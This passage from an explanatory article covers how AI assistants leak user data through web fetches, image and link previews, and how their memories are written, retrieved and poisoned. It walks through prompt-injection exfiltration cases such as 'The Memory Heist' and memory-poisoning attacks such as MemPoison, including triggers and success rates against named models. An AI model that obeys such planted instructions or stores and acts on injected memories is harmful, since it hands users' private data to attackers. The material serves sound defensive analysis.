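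Under this formula, halving the number of fetches halves the leak, while halving the number of permitted addresses removes only one bit per fetch. This favours a cap on fetches, which Anthropic lets developers set. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024) reports that ChatGPT would open only ten addresses per prompt at the time, which limited one attack to ten characters per prompt. With 1,024 permitted addresses, the same cap would allow 100 bits, or about 21 random letters. The attacker could also continue when the user sent another message.

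### Anthropic's rule and "The Memory Heist"

Anthropic uses the conversation, rather than a public index, to determine which addresses Claude may open. As of June 2026, its documentation said that Claude could fetch an address only if it had already appeared in the user's messages, in search or fetch results, or in the results of tools that run in the developer's own software, so Claude could not fetch an address it had made up. Anthropic warned that some risk remained and advised developers to use the fetch tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive.

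The rule does not need a crawler, and it works for new pages. If the grant page went online this morning, the bakery owner can paste in its address and Claude can read it, even if no index contains it. But fetched pages also counted as part of the conversation, so an attacker could add any number of permitted addresses.

Ayush Paul exploited this in "The Memory Heist", published on 9 July 2026 (dyb, *The Read-Only Lie*). He built a website for an imaginary coffee shop. Through the site, he told Claude that AI assistants had to identify their users before continuing (Willison, 2026, *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*). He asked Claude to find the user's profile by following links alphabetically.

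The first page had a link for each letter. When Claude opened one, the server generated another page of links, each with an address one character longer. Claude opened only addresses that appeared on pages it had already fetched, which the rule allowed. By the end, the server's log contained the user's name, home city and employer, spelled out one letter at a time.

The site also used cloaking, and showed these instructions only to Claude's fetcher.

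Each page had 27 links, one for each letter and one for a hyphen, so each fetch carried 4.75 bits. dyb estimates that the whole attack took about 30 fetches and carried about 143 bits. dyb reports that Paul had never directly told Claude his home city, which Claude inferred from the name of a school hackathon. A user checking her stored memories for private facts could easily miss one that a model can infer from something else.

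Anthropic fixed the flaw by preventing the tool from following links in pages it fetches. Willison reports that Anthropic did not pay Paul a bounty because it said it had already identified the problem internally. His account concerns Claude's chat product, so developers who use the API should test whether their version still follows such links.

The fix makes Claude less useful. If the grant page links to a separate page of eligibility rules, Claude can no longer follow the link. It has to find the address through a search, or the owner has to paste it in. dyb suggests, as a compromise, letting Claude follow links only on domains the user has named in the conversation. This would help with the grant but would not protect the owner if example.org itself were the attacker's site.

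The three rules now treat the four origins as follows:

| Origin of the address | Domain allow-list | OpenAI's public index | Anthropic's rule after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed by the user | Only if the site is listed | Yes | Yes |
| Returned by a search | Only if the site is listed | If the index has the exact address | Yes |
| Found in a fetched page | Only if the site is listed | If the index has the exact address | No, unless it also came from the user or a search |
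| Composed by the model | Only if the site is listed | Only if it matches an indexed address | No |

OpenAI's rule would have blocked Paul's original site. His addresses grew by one letter at a time, so covering every ten-character string would take about 206 trillion addresses for the last character alone, and no crawler would index them all. But Paul could have used Radware's method of numbering the positions, which needs only 270 addresses for the same ten characters.

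Anthropic's rule may still have gaps after the fix. An attacker could try to make Claude run searches that return his pages and then choose among the results. According to the documentation, the rule also permits addresses returned by the developer's own tools. If one of those tools reads email, a stranger could supply 26 permitted addresses in a message. If the bakery's document writer returned the text of each draft after saving it, Claude might be able to write a new address into a draft and get it back as a tool result. The rule excludes addresses from Anthropic's own code-running tools, which would otherwise allow this too.

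### Caching and repeat visits

Embrace The Red proposes two further limits for ChatGPT. The software could keep a copy of each page for a few minutes and use it for repeat requests, or it could refuse to visit the same full address twice in a session. Either would interfere with the simplest letter-by-letter attack. If the secret were "coffee", the attacker would see requests for c, o, f and e, but not for the second f or e.

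This doesn't reduce the possible leak by much. Ten different addresses chosen in order from 26 can still carry about 44 bits, compared with 47 if repeats are allowed. An attacker would just need a code that never uses the same address twice, and Radware's numbered addresses and Paul's lengthening ones already met that condition. Rehberger acknowledges that some leakage would remain.

ChatGPT may already have had part of this protection. When Tenable asked about a page that ChatGPT had already opened, ChatGPT answered without visiting the site again.

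Software could also look for suspicious patterns. dyb proposes detecting rapid requests to one domain in which each address is one character longer than the last. This would probably have caught Paul's attack before it had spelled out his full name, but it would miss Radware's version, where the addresses don't get longer. A general limit on rapid fetches from one unfamiliar site therefore seems more useful.

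### Images and outgoing link previews

A rule on the fetch tool doesn't restrict requests that other software makes. Many chat programs display Markdown, a notation that can include an image by its address. If an injected instruction gets the model to write an image address that points to the attacker's server and contains private data, the user's browser sends the data there when it loads the image. This happens without the user clicking anything or the assistant calling its fetch tool.

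Rehberger reported this problem to Microsoft and OpenAI in 2023. Microsoft responded that May with a Content-Security-Policy header, which tells the browser which sites it may load images from. OpenAI used url_safe, but at first left it out of the ChatGPT apps for macOS and iOS, so it did not protect people using those apps. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* later demonstrated a bypass that could expose past conversations.

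PromptArmor found a case where blocking an answer did not stop a malicious image in it from loading. A second model flagged the answer, and the application did not show it to the user. But the log viewer on OpenAI's developer platform rendered Markdown, so the image loaded when a developer opened the conversation to investigate.

Link previews in outgoing messages cause a similar leak. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* describes how this happens when people talk to an agent through Telegram or Slack. If the agent's reply includes an address containing private data, the messaging app requests the page to build a preview, and the attacker gets the data immediately. OpenClaw, a popular agent, was vulnerable with its default Telegram settings.

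The user can turn off previews in OpenClaw's Telegram configuration. Willison (2024) notes that an app posting to Slack can similarly turn off link and media previews in its messages. Both settings stop the automatic request, but a person can still click the link. An agent's developer could also apply a URL provenance rule to every address in an outgoing message, including emails. If the bakery's email agent sent a summary to the accountant, the accountant's software might generate previews that the owner can't turn off.

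### Asking the user, or making no live requests

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the company's current mechanism, Safe Url, which tries to detect when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. Safe Url then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. It also covers page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research, its research agent.

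Confirmation works best when the private data is easy to recognise. The bakery owner would probably stop if she saw her loan balance in an address for a site she had never heard of. She would have much less reason to stop if the address ended in "page/18", and she might not see a warning at all if that page were in the public index.

OpenAI says that most attempts to steal data from ChatGPT fail because the model is trained to refuse them, and that Safe Url handles those it does not refuse. It does not publish rates for either. *The Framing Gap* recorded no leaks in 48 valid trials on ChatGPT, while the model that developers reach through the API leaked in up to 100% of trials. This fits OpenAI's account, but the study could not show which part of the product accounted for the difference.

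OpenAI offers a stricter option, Lockdown Mode, for users at higher risk. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that this mode limits browsing to cached pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The attacker's server receives nothing while ChatGPT browses, however many addresses are in the index and whichever ones the model opens. The bakery owner would lose some up-to-date information, as OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* warns that search results may be limited, stale or unavailable. A cached page can also still contain an injected instruction, which could distort the advice she gets about the grant.

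## How stored memories are written, chosen and inserted

A stored memory can put details of the bakery owner's loan in the context window even if she doesn't mention the loan today. A language model does not retain anything by itself from one conversation to the next. The software around it saves some text and inserts it into a later prompt, where the model reads it like the rest of the prompt. This can go wrong even without an attacker, because the software may save something false or insert a true fact where it isn't relevant.

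### Kinds of memory

An assistant can draw on earlier text in several forms:

| Form | What it contains | Where the loan might appear |
|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | Every message so far in this chat | In the owner's own words, if she mentions it today |
| Saved facts | Short, separate statements | "Owes $18,000 on an equipment loan" |
| Generated profile | A summary that software writes from many chats | In a paragraph about her business |
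| Searchable past chats | The original transcripts | In a March conversation about ovens |
| Memory files | Notes that the model opens and edits | In a file about the bakery's finances |

The current conversation becomes stored memory only when software carries something from it into another chat.

The way a memory is stored matters most when the memory is wrong. If a saved fact is wrong, the user can delete that one line. A profile generated from old chats is harder to correct, because the software may repeat the mistake when it next summarises them. Transcripts keep the context that a one-line fact leaves out, but a long history may be too large for the model to read at once.

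Memory files give the model the most control. In a tool that Anthropic offers developers, Claude checks a memory directory before starting a task and chooses which files to open. It can also create, update and delete files there.

### From a remark to a saved fact

Suppose the owner wrote in March that her new oven was excellent, although she still owed $18,000 on it. A typical system would handle the remark like this:

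1. A model extracts a possible memory, such as "Owes $18,000 on an equipment loan".
2. The model, or a set of rules, decides whether to save it.
3. The software looks for existing memories on the same subject.
4. It adds the new memory, merges it with an old one or replaces the old one.
5. When a later request arrives, the software retrieves memories that look relevant.
6. It inserts them into the prompt.
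7. The user or an expiry rule eventually deletes the memory.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) summarises OpenAI's policy on what ChatGPT should remember. Under this policy, ChatGPT should save details that will be useful in later conversations, such as preferences and recurring tasks. Unless the user asks, it should not save trivial or short-lived facts, or sensitive ones such as those about health or religion.

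The fourth step is harder than it looks. If the owner says in August that she has paid off $3,000, the software could add the new balance and leave the old one, so a later prompt contains both. It could replace the old balance, but this would erase a correct fact if she was talking about a different loan. It could also keep both with dates and leave the answering model to determine which is current.

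Some memories become false as time passes, even if the user says nothing. OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives the example of a user who once asked for a dinner recommendation in Singapore. After the trip, the user asks for takeaway that is still open, and ChatGPT suggests places in Singapore. OpenAI's newer system can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to the past tense once the trip is over. This works for a trip with a date, but it wouldn't work for the owner's loan balance unless the software also had her repayment schedule.

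### What ChatGPT saves without being asked

To study memories from real accounts, Dash and colleagues recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States. The users requested copies of their own data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated them. The donated histories contained 2,050 memories from 65 of the users.

Dash and colleagues searched the message before each memory for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget" to find out whether the user or ChatGPT had initiated the memory. Only 84 messages, or 4%, contained such a request, so they attribute the other 96% of memories to ChatGPT. A keyword search would miss a user who wrote "keep in mind", and it could wrongly count a message about saving money. But it would have to miss a very large number of requests to change the conclusion.

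The researchers also had GPT-4o label the memories' contents. About 28% of memories contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% contained data in its specially protected categories, most often health. ChatGPT had saved health information about 35% of participants. This fits poorly with OpenAI's policy, because even if all 84 requests had concerned specially protected data, they could not account for the roughly 140 memories that contained it. The percentages are rough because GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators only 74% of the time.

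The abstract also reports that 84% of memories are "directly grounded" in what users wrote. This figure is actually the average share of a memory's words that appear anywhere in the user's history, and a long history will contain most common words. When the researchers compared each memory with only the message that triggered it, the share was 47%.

In their other, more informative test, GPT-4o compared each memory with the user's history and classified 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the unsupported ones may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o wasn't given. Others were guesses, as when one participant asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." That is probably true, but the same request on behalf of a friend would have produced a false memory.

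Some of what we know about ChatGPT's process comes only from outside inspection like this. Dash and colleagues found the memories by searching the exported histories for a tool called "bio", which OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* does not mention. Their data predates the system OpenAI introduced in mid-2026, so the percentages may have changed.

### Choosing memories by similarity

A common way to retrieve memories is to compare their meaning with the meaning of the request. A model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like an arrow pointing in some direction. Texts about similar subjects get arrows that point in similar directions. If q is the embedding of the request and m is the embedding of a memory, their cosine similarity is

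cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| × |m|).

To get q · m, the software multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. |q| is the length of arrow q, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way. The software ranks all memories by score and keeps the top k.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, which have no simple meaning individually. For illustration, suppose there are only three, which measure how much a text concerns grants and applications, running a food business, and debt. The owner's message, "Read https://example.org/grant and tell me whether I should apply", might become (3, 1, 0). For the loan memory, (1, 1, 3), the calculation is

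(3×1 + 1×1 + 0×3) / (√10 × √11) = 4 / 10.49 = 0.38.

Here are the scores for three of her memories. The last column shows what happens if the software adds the text of the grant page to the request, which changes the request's embedding to (3, 2, 2):

| Memory | Embedding | Message only | Message and page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped her nephew apply for a student grant | (4, 0, 1) | 0.92 | 0.82 |
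| Runs a bakery with one colleague | (1, 3, 0) | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Owes $18,000 on an equipment loan | (1, 1, 3) | 0.38 | 0.80 |

If k is 2 and the software searches with the message alone, it retrieves the memories about the nephew and the bakery. The nephew's grant is irrelevant, but that memory matches because the message is also about applying for a grant. The memory about the loan is left out because the owner didn't mention debt. A minimum score would not help, since any cut-off low enough to include the loan would also include the nephew. Raising k to 3 would include the loan here, but with hundreds of memories it would also bring in more irrelevant ones.

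Adding the page brings in the memory about the loan in place of the one about the bakery. It also gives whoever controls example.org some influence over which private facts enter the prompt. A page with a lot of text about debt would tend to bring up memories about debt.

A model can improve on this by writing its own searches. After reading the grant's rules, it could search the memories for "business loans" and then for "number of staff". This takes longer, and it works only if the model identifies which facts could change its answer.

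### Inserting everything or searching on demand

Saved facts are often short enough to insert all at once. If the owner had 200 saved facts of 15 tokens each, they would take up 3,000 tokens, or 0.3% of a million-token context window. The fact about the loan would then always be included when she needed it, but it would also be included when she asked for a birthday message, and the model would have to leave it out of its reply every time it was irrelevant.

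Searching stored memories on demand keeps most private facts out of most prompts. As with Omi, though, the assistant may overlook the loan when a question doesn't look personal.

Venkatachary (2026) explains in *Building Personal Intelligence* that a user's emails and photos often exceed Gemini's million-token context window by "orders of magnitude". Google therefore uses what it calls context packing, in which software finds relevant pieces of personal data and condenses them for the model. Gemini skips this step for general questions, which makes those answers faster.

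ChatGPT seems to combine the two approaches. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* advises people to use saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT searches the user's history when context is likely to improve the answer, rather than for every response.

### Memory in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's saved memories in April 2024, which ChatGPT wrote only during conversations. In April 2025 OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that reads many past chats and compiles memories from them. At first dreaming only supplemented the list of saved memories. The 2026 version maintains a broader summary, though some users can switch back to the list. OpenAI says ChatGPT may also draw on custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. OpenAI's description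 does not cover how ChatGPT ranks memories or where in the prompt it puts them.

Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction, from a summary to separate notes. Claude's earlier system summarised the user's chats every 24 hours and added the summary to every new conversation outside a project. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude now saves individual topics while the user is chatting. If the grant's deadline changes, the owner's next conversation can already include the new date. On paid plans, Claude can also search past chats when the user asks, and each search appears in the conversation as a tool call.

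Claude keeps a separate memory for each project, so the owner could confine the bakery's finances to one project. Outside projects, Claude now uses the same memory in chat and in Cowork, Anthropic's product for handing over longer tasks, according to the company's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*.

By default, Claude does not save sensitive topics such as health, religion and politics. If the user turns on a setting to save them, Claude shows a notice each time it does. It never saves government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even if the user asks. The owner's loan balance is not on either list, so Claude might well save it.

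Gemini can use facts that the user has asked it to save, past chats, and data from connected Google apps. 9to5Google (2026) reported in February that Google was extending the use of past chats to free users everywhere except Europe. The feature later reached the UK, where Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* says it is on by default. Connected apps are off by default (Woodward, 2026, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*). Woodward describes queuing at a tyre shop and asking Gemini for his minivan's licence plate number, which it found in one of his photos.

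He had never told Gemini the number. Connected apps give an assistant facts that the user never chose to tell it. Other people, including strangers, wrote many of the emails it can read, so it draws conclusions about the user partly from what they wrote.

Users can also move memories between companies' assistants. Google's *Make the switch* describes how a user can paste a prompt into another assistant, get a summary of their preferences, and paste that summary into Gemini. This also copies over any mistakes in the summary.

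### What memory improves

The benefit of memory is clearest when a user would otherwise have to repeat technical details. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks what to buy so that their underwater camera can control its flashes automatically. Without memory, ChatGPT lists the types of parts and leaves the user to check which ones fit together. With a record of the camera, its housing and both flash models, it names a specific trigger and warns that no single trigger is likely to work with both flashes.

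OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT recalls a fact that the prompt requires, follows the user's preferences, and accounts for time that has passed. It reports that the 2026 system recalls relevant facts better than earlier systems and brings a "substantial lift" on questions where time matters. These are the company's own tests, and its examples are requests where memory should help. Good results on them would not measure how often ChatGPT brings up a memory when it shouldn't.

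Independent tests have had a similar gap. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) notes that existing memory benchmarks measure whether models can recall stored content. An assistant that mentioned the nephew's grant in every answer could score well on them.

### Irrelevant and mistaken personalisation

Google has published a list of Gemini's errors but doesn't say how common they are. Venkatachary calls one of them "tunnel vision". For example, a user who likes coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia, and Gemini plans the trip around coffee shops. The stored fact is true and somewhat relevant to travel, but Gemini gives it too much weight.

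Other errors come from reading too much into a record. Gemini may suggest more concerts because of a receipt for heavy metal tickets that the user bought for a brother. Woodward mentions a parent who doesn't like golf but has hundreds of photos from a golf course because he goes there for his son. Gemini may also recommend the sequel to a book that the user returned the next day.

A user's corrections don't always last. Venkatachary gives the example of a user who tells Gemini they don't usually eat steak, then gets a steakhouse recommendation a week later. Gemini may also miss a user's divorce and suggest an anniversary dinner.

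Memory could also make an assistant agree with its user too readily. Dash and colleagues warn that constantly adapting answers to a person's stated beliefs could trap that person in a conversational filter bubble. This is plausible, but they studied stored memories rather than ChatGPT's later answers, so their results don't show how often it happens.

### Telling the wrong person

A memory can be accurate and relevant to the user but still inappropriate to share, depending on who receives it and for what purpose. Researchers call this idea contextual integrity. For example, the owner's loan belongs in a grant application that asks about debts, but not in an email asking her landlord to fix a leak. The assistant's email agent could include the loan in that email if the main model passed it on.

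CIMemories, a benchmark that Mireshghallah and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether models respect such limits. According to *Loose Lips* (2026), it contains 10 invented users with an average of 147 personal attributes each, and 49 tasks per user, such as negotiating with a landlord or writing to an employer. GPT-5 decided whether sharing each attribute would be appropriate for each task. In an example from *Privacy Collapse* (2026), a loan application that reveals the applicant's medical history counts as a violation.

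*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* reports that frontier models had violation rates of up to 69% on CIMemories. The rate is a share of attributes, so it doesn't mean that 69% of messages contained a leak.

Even a small risk of leaking private information in each task adds up over many tasks. *It Takes Two* (2026) counts an attribute as leaked if the model ever discloses it inappropriately. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, about 26% of attributes had leaked after 48 tasks. If every task carried the same independent risk, a chance of about 0.6% per task would produce that figure. An assistant could therefore seem discreet in any one email and still reveal a quarter of a user's private attributes over a few months.

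The results depend on invented users and on GPT-5's judgments of what is appropriate. People might disagree, for example, about whether a tenant should mention an illness to a landlord. The benchmark is stronger evidence that models have trouble with these decisions than of how often commercial assistants reveal information their users would not want shared.

Telling the model to be careful doesn't fully solve the problem, because restrictive instructions tend to make models withhold information that the task needs. Training with the method proposed in *It Takes Two* kept the leak rate below 5%, but *Privacy Collapse* found that training a model to be more helpful can make it worse at distinguishing necessary disclosures from inappropriate ones.

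### Memories in search queries

Saved memories can also leave the system through web searches, because ChatGPT may use them when it rewrites a question for an outside search provider, as in the earlier example of the vegan in San Francisco. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT releases Memory with Search* reports that ChatGPT can also use insights from past chats. If so, a remark the user never asked ChatGPT to save could still shape a query.

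One question can produce several queries, and ChatGPT can add a stored fact to any of them. In another of OpenAI's examples, a biotech researcher asks about a type of cancer drug, and ChatGPT first searches for the general subject and then, after seeing the results, for a particular drug and conference. For the bakery owner, the first query might be "grants for bakeries with two staff" and the second "small business grant existing equipment loan".

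OpenAI does not send any of these providers the user's IP address or account information. For Enterprise and Edu workspaces, it also rules out sending device IDs and session IDs. However, ChatGPT may send the provider the user's general location, which it estimates from the IP address. In a small town, a query about a two-person bakery with an equipment loan might describe only one business.

URL provenance rules don't prevent this, because the provider is the intended recipient and the query is part of the product's normal operation. The risk is much smaller than in an attack, since the data goes to a company with a privacy policy instead of an attacker. But the owner can't retract the query, and if she later deletes the memory, the provider may still have the search in its records.

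A developer can keep memories out of the search query by making the assistant search before it retrieves them. The model can still use the memories afterwards to rule out grants that the owner's loan disqualifies her from. The owner can also keep her memories out of the query by asking in an unpersonalised temporary chat in ChatGPT.

### What users can see, edit and delete

All three assistants let users review memories and turn the feature off, but the details differ:

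| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user can review | A summary or a list of saved facts | Every saved topic | Saved facts and past chats |
| How to correct a memory | Edit it or tell ChatGPT | Edit the topic or tell Claude | Edit the saved fact or tell Gemini |
| What deleting a chat leaves behind | Any separate saved memory | Memories that came from the chat | The same information in connected apps |
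| Chat that creates no memories | Temporary chat | Incognito chat | Temporary chat |

ChatGPT's summary may omit things it can still use. ChatGPT may also show sources under a personalised answer, but OpenAI warns that these might not include everything that shaped the answer. Gemini usually adds a "Your saved info" label when it uses a saved fact, though Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* says the label can be wrong. An owner who finds nothing about her loan in these displays therefore can't be sure it didn't affect the answer.

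Deleting a fact can take several steps. To remove information about her loan from ChatGPT, the owner would have to delete the saved memory, the chat where she first mentioned the loan, and any uploaded file or connected email that contained the information. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option makes it mention the loan less often but doesn't delete the information. OpenAI may also keep a log of a deleted memory for up to 30 days. Google tells Gemini users to delete the relevant chats and disconnect the app that holds the information, because Gemini could retrieve it again from either one.

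Claude's newer system is worse in one respect, because saved topics remain after a conversation is deleted until the user deletes them separately. Under the old system, deleting a conversation also removed its contents from the summary, usually within a day. Anthropic lets users see every topic, so the owner could find the loan and remove it, but she would have to know that deleting the chat was not enough.

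The private modes also vary. A temporary chat in ChatGPT can still use existing memories unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before starting. Turning off Personal Intelligence for one Gemini chat stops Gemini from using stored information in that chat, but Google may still save the chat and use it to personalise later ones. Google doesn't use Gemini's temporary chats to personalise later ones, but Android Authority reports that it keeps them for up to 72 hours.

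A user can also prevent some memories from being stored by rewording a question. Dash and colleagues built a tool that rewrites questions to remove personal details, so that "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" They report that over 94% of the rewritten questions no longer linked the sensitive information to the person asking. The bakery owner could ask whether a business with an $18,000 loan should apply for the grant, without saying that the business is hers.

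## How outside content plants false memories

Memory poisoning means causing an assistant to store false or hostile content that affects later conversations. Suppose the grant page contains a hidden sentence that gets the assistant to save "The user's accountant now uses books@attacker.example". The assistant's advice about the grant may still be good, but a month later, when the bakery owner asks it to send her accounts to her accountant, the email agent sends them to the attacker.

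Attackers often plant false memories through indirect prompt injection. A planted memory can affect any later conversation that retrieves it, whereas an ordinary injection stops working when the conversation ends.

Some false memories are mistakes rather than attacks. When ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana" because someone asked for similar bands, it made an extraction error. Users can also enter false facts by accident, such as by typing $81,000 instead of $18,000. Both kinds of mistake look the same in storage as a memory planted by an attacker. But only in memory poisoning has someone chosen the false content for its effect, and they may also have worded it so that the software will save it and retrieve it later.

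### Whether a memory records what the user said

A stored memory isn't necessarily more trustworthy than a web page, because the software that writes memories often reads the whole context window, including web pages, emails and tool results. If the software saves a sentence from a page as "The user prefers...", nothing in the saved text shows that the user never said it.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways that text gets into an agent's long-term memory, all of which an attacker can exploit:

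- **An explicit instruction.** The agent saves something because text in its context window tells it to. A web page can contain such an instruction.
- **A standing policy.** The system prompt tells the agent to save anything useful. An attacker can state a false fact that looks useful, such as a made-up company procedure, without giving any instruction.
- **Compaction.** When the context window fills up or a session ends, a model condenses the conversation into notes. An attacker can repeat a claim so that the model treats it as important.
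- **Learning a procedure.** The agent turns a task it has finished into reusable steps. If an attacker added a step to the task, the agent may repeat that step every time.

### Written, retrieved and acted on

A planted memory does harm only if the software writes it, a later conversation retrieves it, and the model acts on it. For illustration, suppose the chance of writing it is 0.9, the chance of retrieving it once written is 0.5, and the chance of acting on it once retrieved is 0.4. The chance of an effect in one later conversation is then

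0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.18.

Now suppose the owner has ten later conversations, and that what happens in one doesn't affect the others. If the memory was written, each conversation has a 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 chance of an effect, so the chance of at least one effect in ten conversations is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89. The software writes the memory only once, so we multiply by the 0.9 chance of that step just once, which gives about 0.80.

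Real conversations aren't independent in this way. The assistant may never retrieve a memory about the owner's accountant during ten conversations about cake recipes, but it may retrieve that memory every time she writes her weekly email to him.

An attack can therefore have a high write rate and still do very little harm. If a false memory were always written, but had a 0.05 chance of being retrieved and a 0.05 chance of being acted on once retrieved, it would affect only one conversation in 400.

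Dash, Ge and colleagues ran 3,240 test cases on two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. They checked whether the agent had saved the planted content, then asked a related question in a new session. On average, OpenClaw saved the content in 34% of cases and Hermes in 67%. We calculated how often the content was both saved and affected the later session by multiplying the save rate for each type of attack by the share of saved memories that had an effect. The averages were about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

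The likely reason is that Hermes puts its stored memories in the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves them only when the model calls a search tool. These results come from one model, GPT-OSS-120B. In the web and email tasks, the researchers pasted in the hostile text as a labelled block instead of having the agent fetch it.

### "Hidden in Memory"

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tests all three stages in the most detail. The attacker in these tests controls a document that the user asks about, but can't see the user's memories or take part in later conversations.

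The researchers wanted one attack text that could plant any false memory from any document. One model proposed wordings, another explained why they had failed, and the first then proposed new ones. The researchers developed the text against a small model and chose the final version using two Claude models that weren't in the main test. They could also reword the false memory to bring its embedding closer to those of questions the user might ask later, which makes a similarity search more likely to retrieve it.

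The main test paired 700 documents, such as news articles, court decisions and code, with false memories. Of these memories, 500 concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or personal details, and 200 were meant to change what an agent does. The researchers counted a memory as written only if another model judged that it kept the attacker's meaning. They then tested 400 of the memories in new conversations, half on related subjects and half on unrelated ones.

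The table gives write rates for models that controlled their own memory tool. The last two columns show how often the model acted on a memory once it had been retrieved in a related conversation:

| Model | Written: beliefs and preferences | Written: agent actions | Acted on: beliefs and preferences | Acted on: agent actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
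| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

Write rates were lower for every model when a separate program managed the memories, though they still reached 86.4% with DeepSeek.

The planted memories came up in 90% to 98% of later conversations on a related subject, but in only 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. The abstract's figure of 60% to 89% for agent actions applies only to related conversations. In unrelated ones, models acted on 6% to 17% of these memories, even when the memories were in the context window.

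Pulipaka and colleagues report that the whole chain succeeded in 41% to 74% of related conversations for beliefs and preferences, and in 3% to 66% for agent actions. In unrelated conversations, the highest rates were 1% and 5%, respectively. An attacker would therefore do best with a subject that comes up often, such as where to send an email.

We can't use GPT-5.5's 99.8% write rate to estimate how often ChatGPT would save a planted memory. The rate fell when the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the document format and memory tool of Claude or Gemini, so it depends on the software around the model as well. They also had to reconstruct parts of some commercial systems from leaked or inferred prompts. On the real websites, the attack planted the memory in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude and 22 of 25 on Kimi. These attempts show that the attack works on real products, but we can't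 calculate its overall success rate from them because the researchers chose them from attacks that had already worked.

They also tested defences that instruct the model. A simple warning against saving memories from outside content stopped the attack on Gemini entirely, but GPT-5.5 still saved 94.6% of the false beliefs and preferences. A warning refined automatically by software cut the rate to 1.2% for GPT-5.5 and 6.2% for Kimi. When the researchers developed a new attack against the refined warning, those rates rose to 15.2% and 64.6%. Combining the simple warning with tags around outside content kept four of the six models below 4%, even against the new attack, but DeepSeek still saved more than half.

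The models with warnings still saved memories when a user directly asked them to. This is reassuring, but it doesn't cover the common case of a user who wants something remembered without having to ask. If the owner uploads her own loan agreement, she may want the assistant to remember the balance, and a rule against learning from documents would prevent that.

### Attackers with other kinds of access

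Some attackers can only send the user a message. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested such attacks on an office assistant that reads incoming emails and calendar invitations. They tried 16 scenarios on five memory systems, each with four models. In one scenario, an email claims that a colleague has a new address, and the assistant later uses that address for a message to the colleague.

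The assistants saved about 98% of the planted content. Most of these systems save nearly everything they receive, so the high rate is weak evidence of how persuasive the emails were. Once a planted memory was stored, assistants acted on it about 60% of the time on average. ExpeL, which stores records of past tasks and treats them as examples instead of facts, had the lowest rates.

Other attackers can talk to the agent themselves. In 2025, Dong and colleagues introduced MINJA, an attack that uses only queries to get an agent to store false chains of reasoning. These lead the agent to a wrong answer when another user asks a particular question. Torres and colleagues consider such attacks impractical because an outsider would need the user's login. That is true of the bakery owner's private assistant, but not of one shared by a team. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example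 of Claude Tag, an Anthropic agent that serves everyone in a Slack channel and builds up a shared memory. Any member, or anyone who takes over a member's account, could try to plant false memories there.

Wang and colleagues reran MINJA and found that ordinary memory processing makes it less effective. When the software stored text unchanged, MINJA produced the attacker's answer in 6% to 45% of tests, depending on the agent. With three systems that extract and rewrite facts before saving them, it did so in 1% to 26%. These systems tend to drop parts of the false reasoning or split it into separate memories.

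Their own attack, MemPoison, is designed to survive this step. It ties the false claim to a trigger, a short phrase that resembles a name, because models usually keep names intact when they rewrite text. It also adjusts the phrase so that texts containing it have similar embeddings. A later question that includes the phrase retrieves the planted memory, even among thousands of others. MemPoison succeeded from start to finish in 77% to 95% of tests on the same three systems. The later question has to contain the trigger, though, so an attacker would have to get the phrase in front of the user or into something the assistant reads.

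When Wang and colleagues planted the false claim without a trigger, the systems saved it in 87% to 100% of attempts, but it changed none of their answers.

The four papers measured different things, so their rates aren't directly comparable:

| Paper | What the attacker can do | Planted memory written | Later effect | Defences tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hidden in Memory* | Alter a document the user asks about | 6.5% to 99.8% with the model's own memory tool | 3% to 74% for the whole chain, in related conversations | Warnings, tags, a document scanner |
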